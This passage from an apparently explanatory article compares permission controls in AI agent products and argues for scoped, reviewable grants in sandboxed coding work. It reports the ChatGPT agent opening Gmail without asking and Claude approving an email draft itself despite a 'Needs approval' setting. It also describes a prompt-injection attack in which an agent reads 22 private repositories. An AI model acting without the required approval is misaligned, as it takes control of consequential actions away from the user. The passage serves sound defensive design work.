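| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | It opened Gmail there without asking |
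| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself |
| Claude Cowork | Grants access to folders | The app has no way to revoke the grant |
| Codex | Prompts, with optional review by a model | The review covers every tool in the session or none |

In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the user had chosen "Needs approval". Its stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In Claude Cowork, permissions don't carry over to a new session, but they remain when the user reopens an old one. These products are closed and change often, so the findings describe only what two researchers saw from the outside over a few weeks.

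Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. A permission that a user can't withdraw belongs in C permanently, even if the user meant to grant it only briefly.

In the attack on the 48 repositories, the elastic scheme would combine 22 requests into one prompt, showing the owner that an agent summarising public issues is asking to read 22 private repositories. The problem is easier to recognise there than in 22 separate prompts. Parkinson and colleagues propose writing the prompt's explanation from facts the issuer holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, because an injected instruction could control the agent's own explanation. They have not tested whether owners would make better decisions with these prompts.

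### Broad grants in a sandbox, and where to narrow

Some operators may prefer not to narrow permissions at all inside a well-built sandbox. If an agent works on a disposable copy of a project and the sandbox contains no useful credentials, the worst it can do to the files is ruin the copy. Dividing the project into permitted and forbidden files would protect little and might stop the repair, much as the classifier stopped a fifth of the office tasks. A broad grant also removes most prompts, so the user can give more attention to the few that remain, and nobody has to predict which files the agent will need.

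That argument is weaker when the agent's actions have effects outside the sandbox. A sandbox doesn't narrow what the GitHub token permits, and restoring a copy of the project doesn't unsend an email or make a published file private again. Parkinson and colleagues would put anything whose misuse can't be undone under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

The coding assistant can combine both approaches. It gets full write access to a sandboxed copy of one repository, with a token that can only read the original. When the repair is ready, it requests a short-lived permission to merge that one change, and the user reviews the change before granting the permission. A job with 200 commands and one merge then prompts the user once instead of up to 201 times, at the only step that affects other people.
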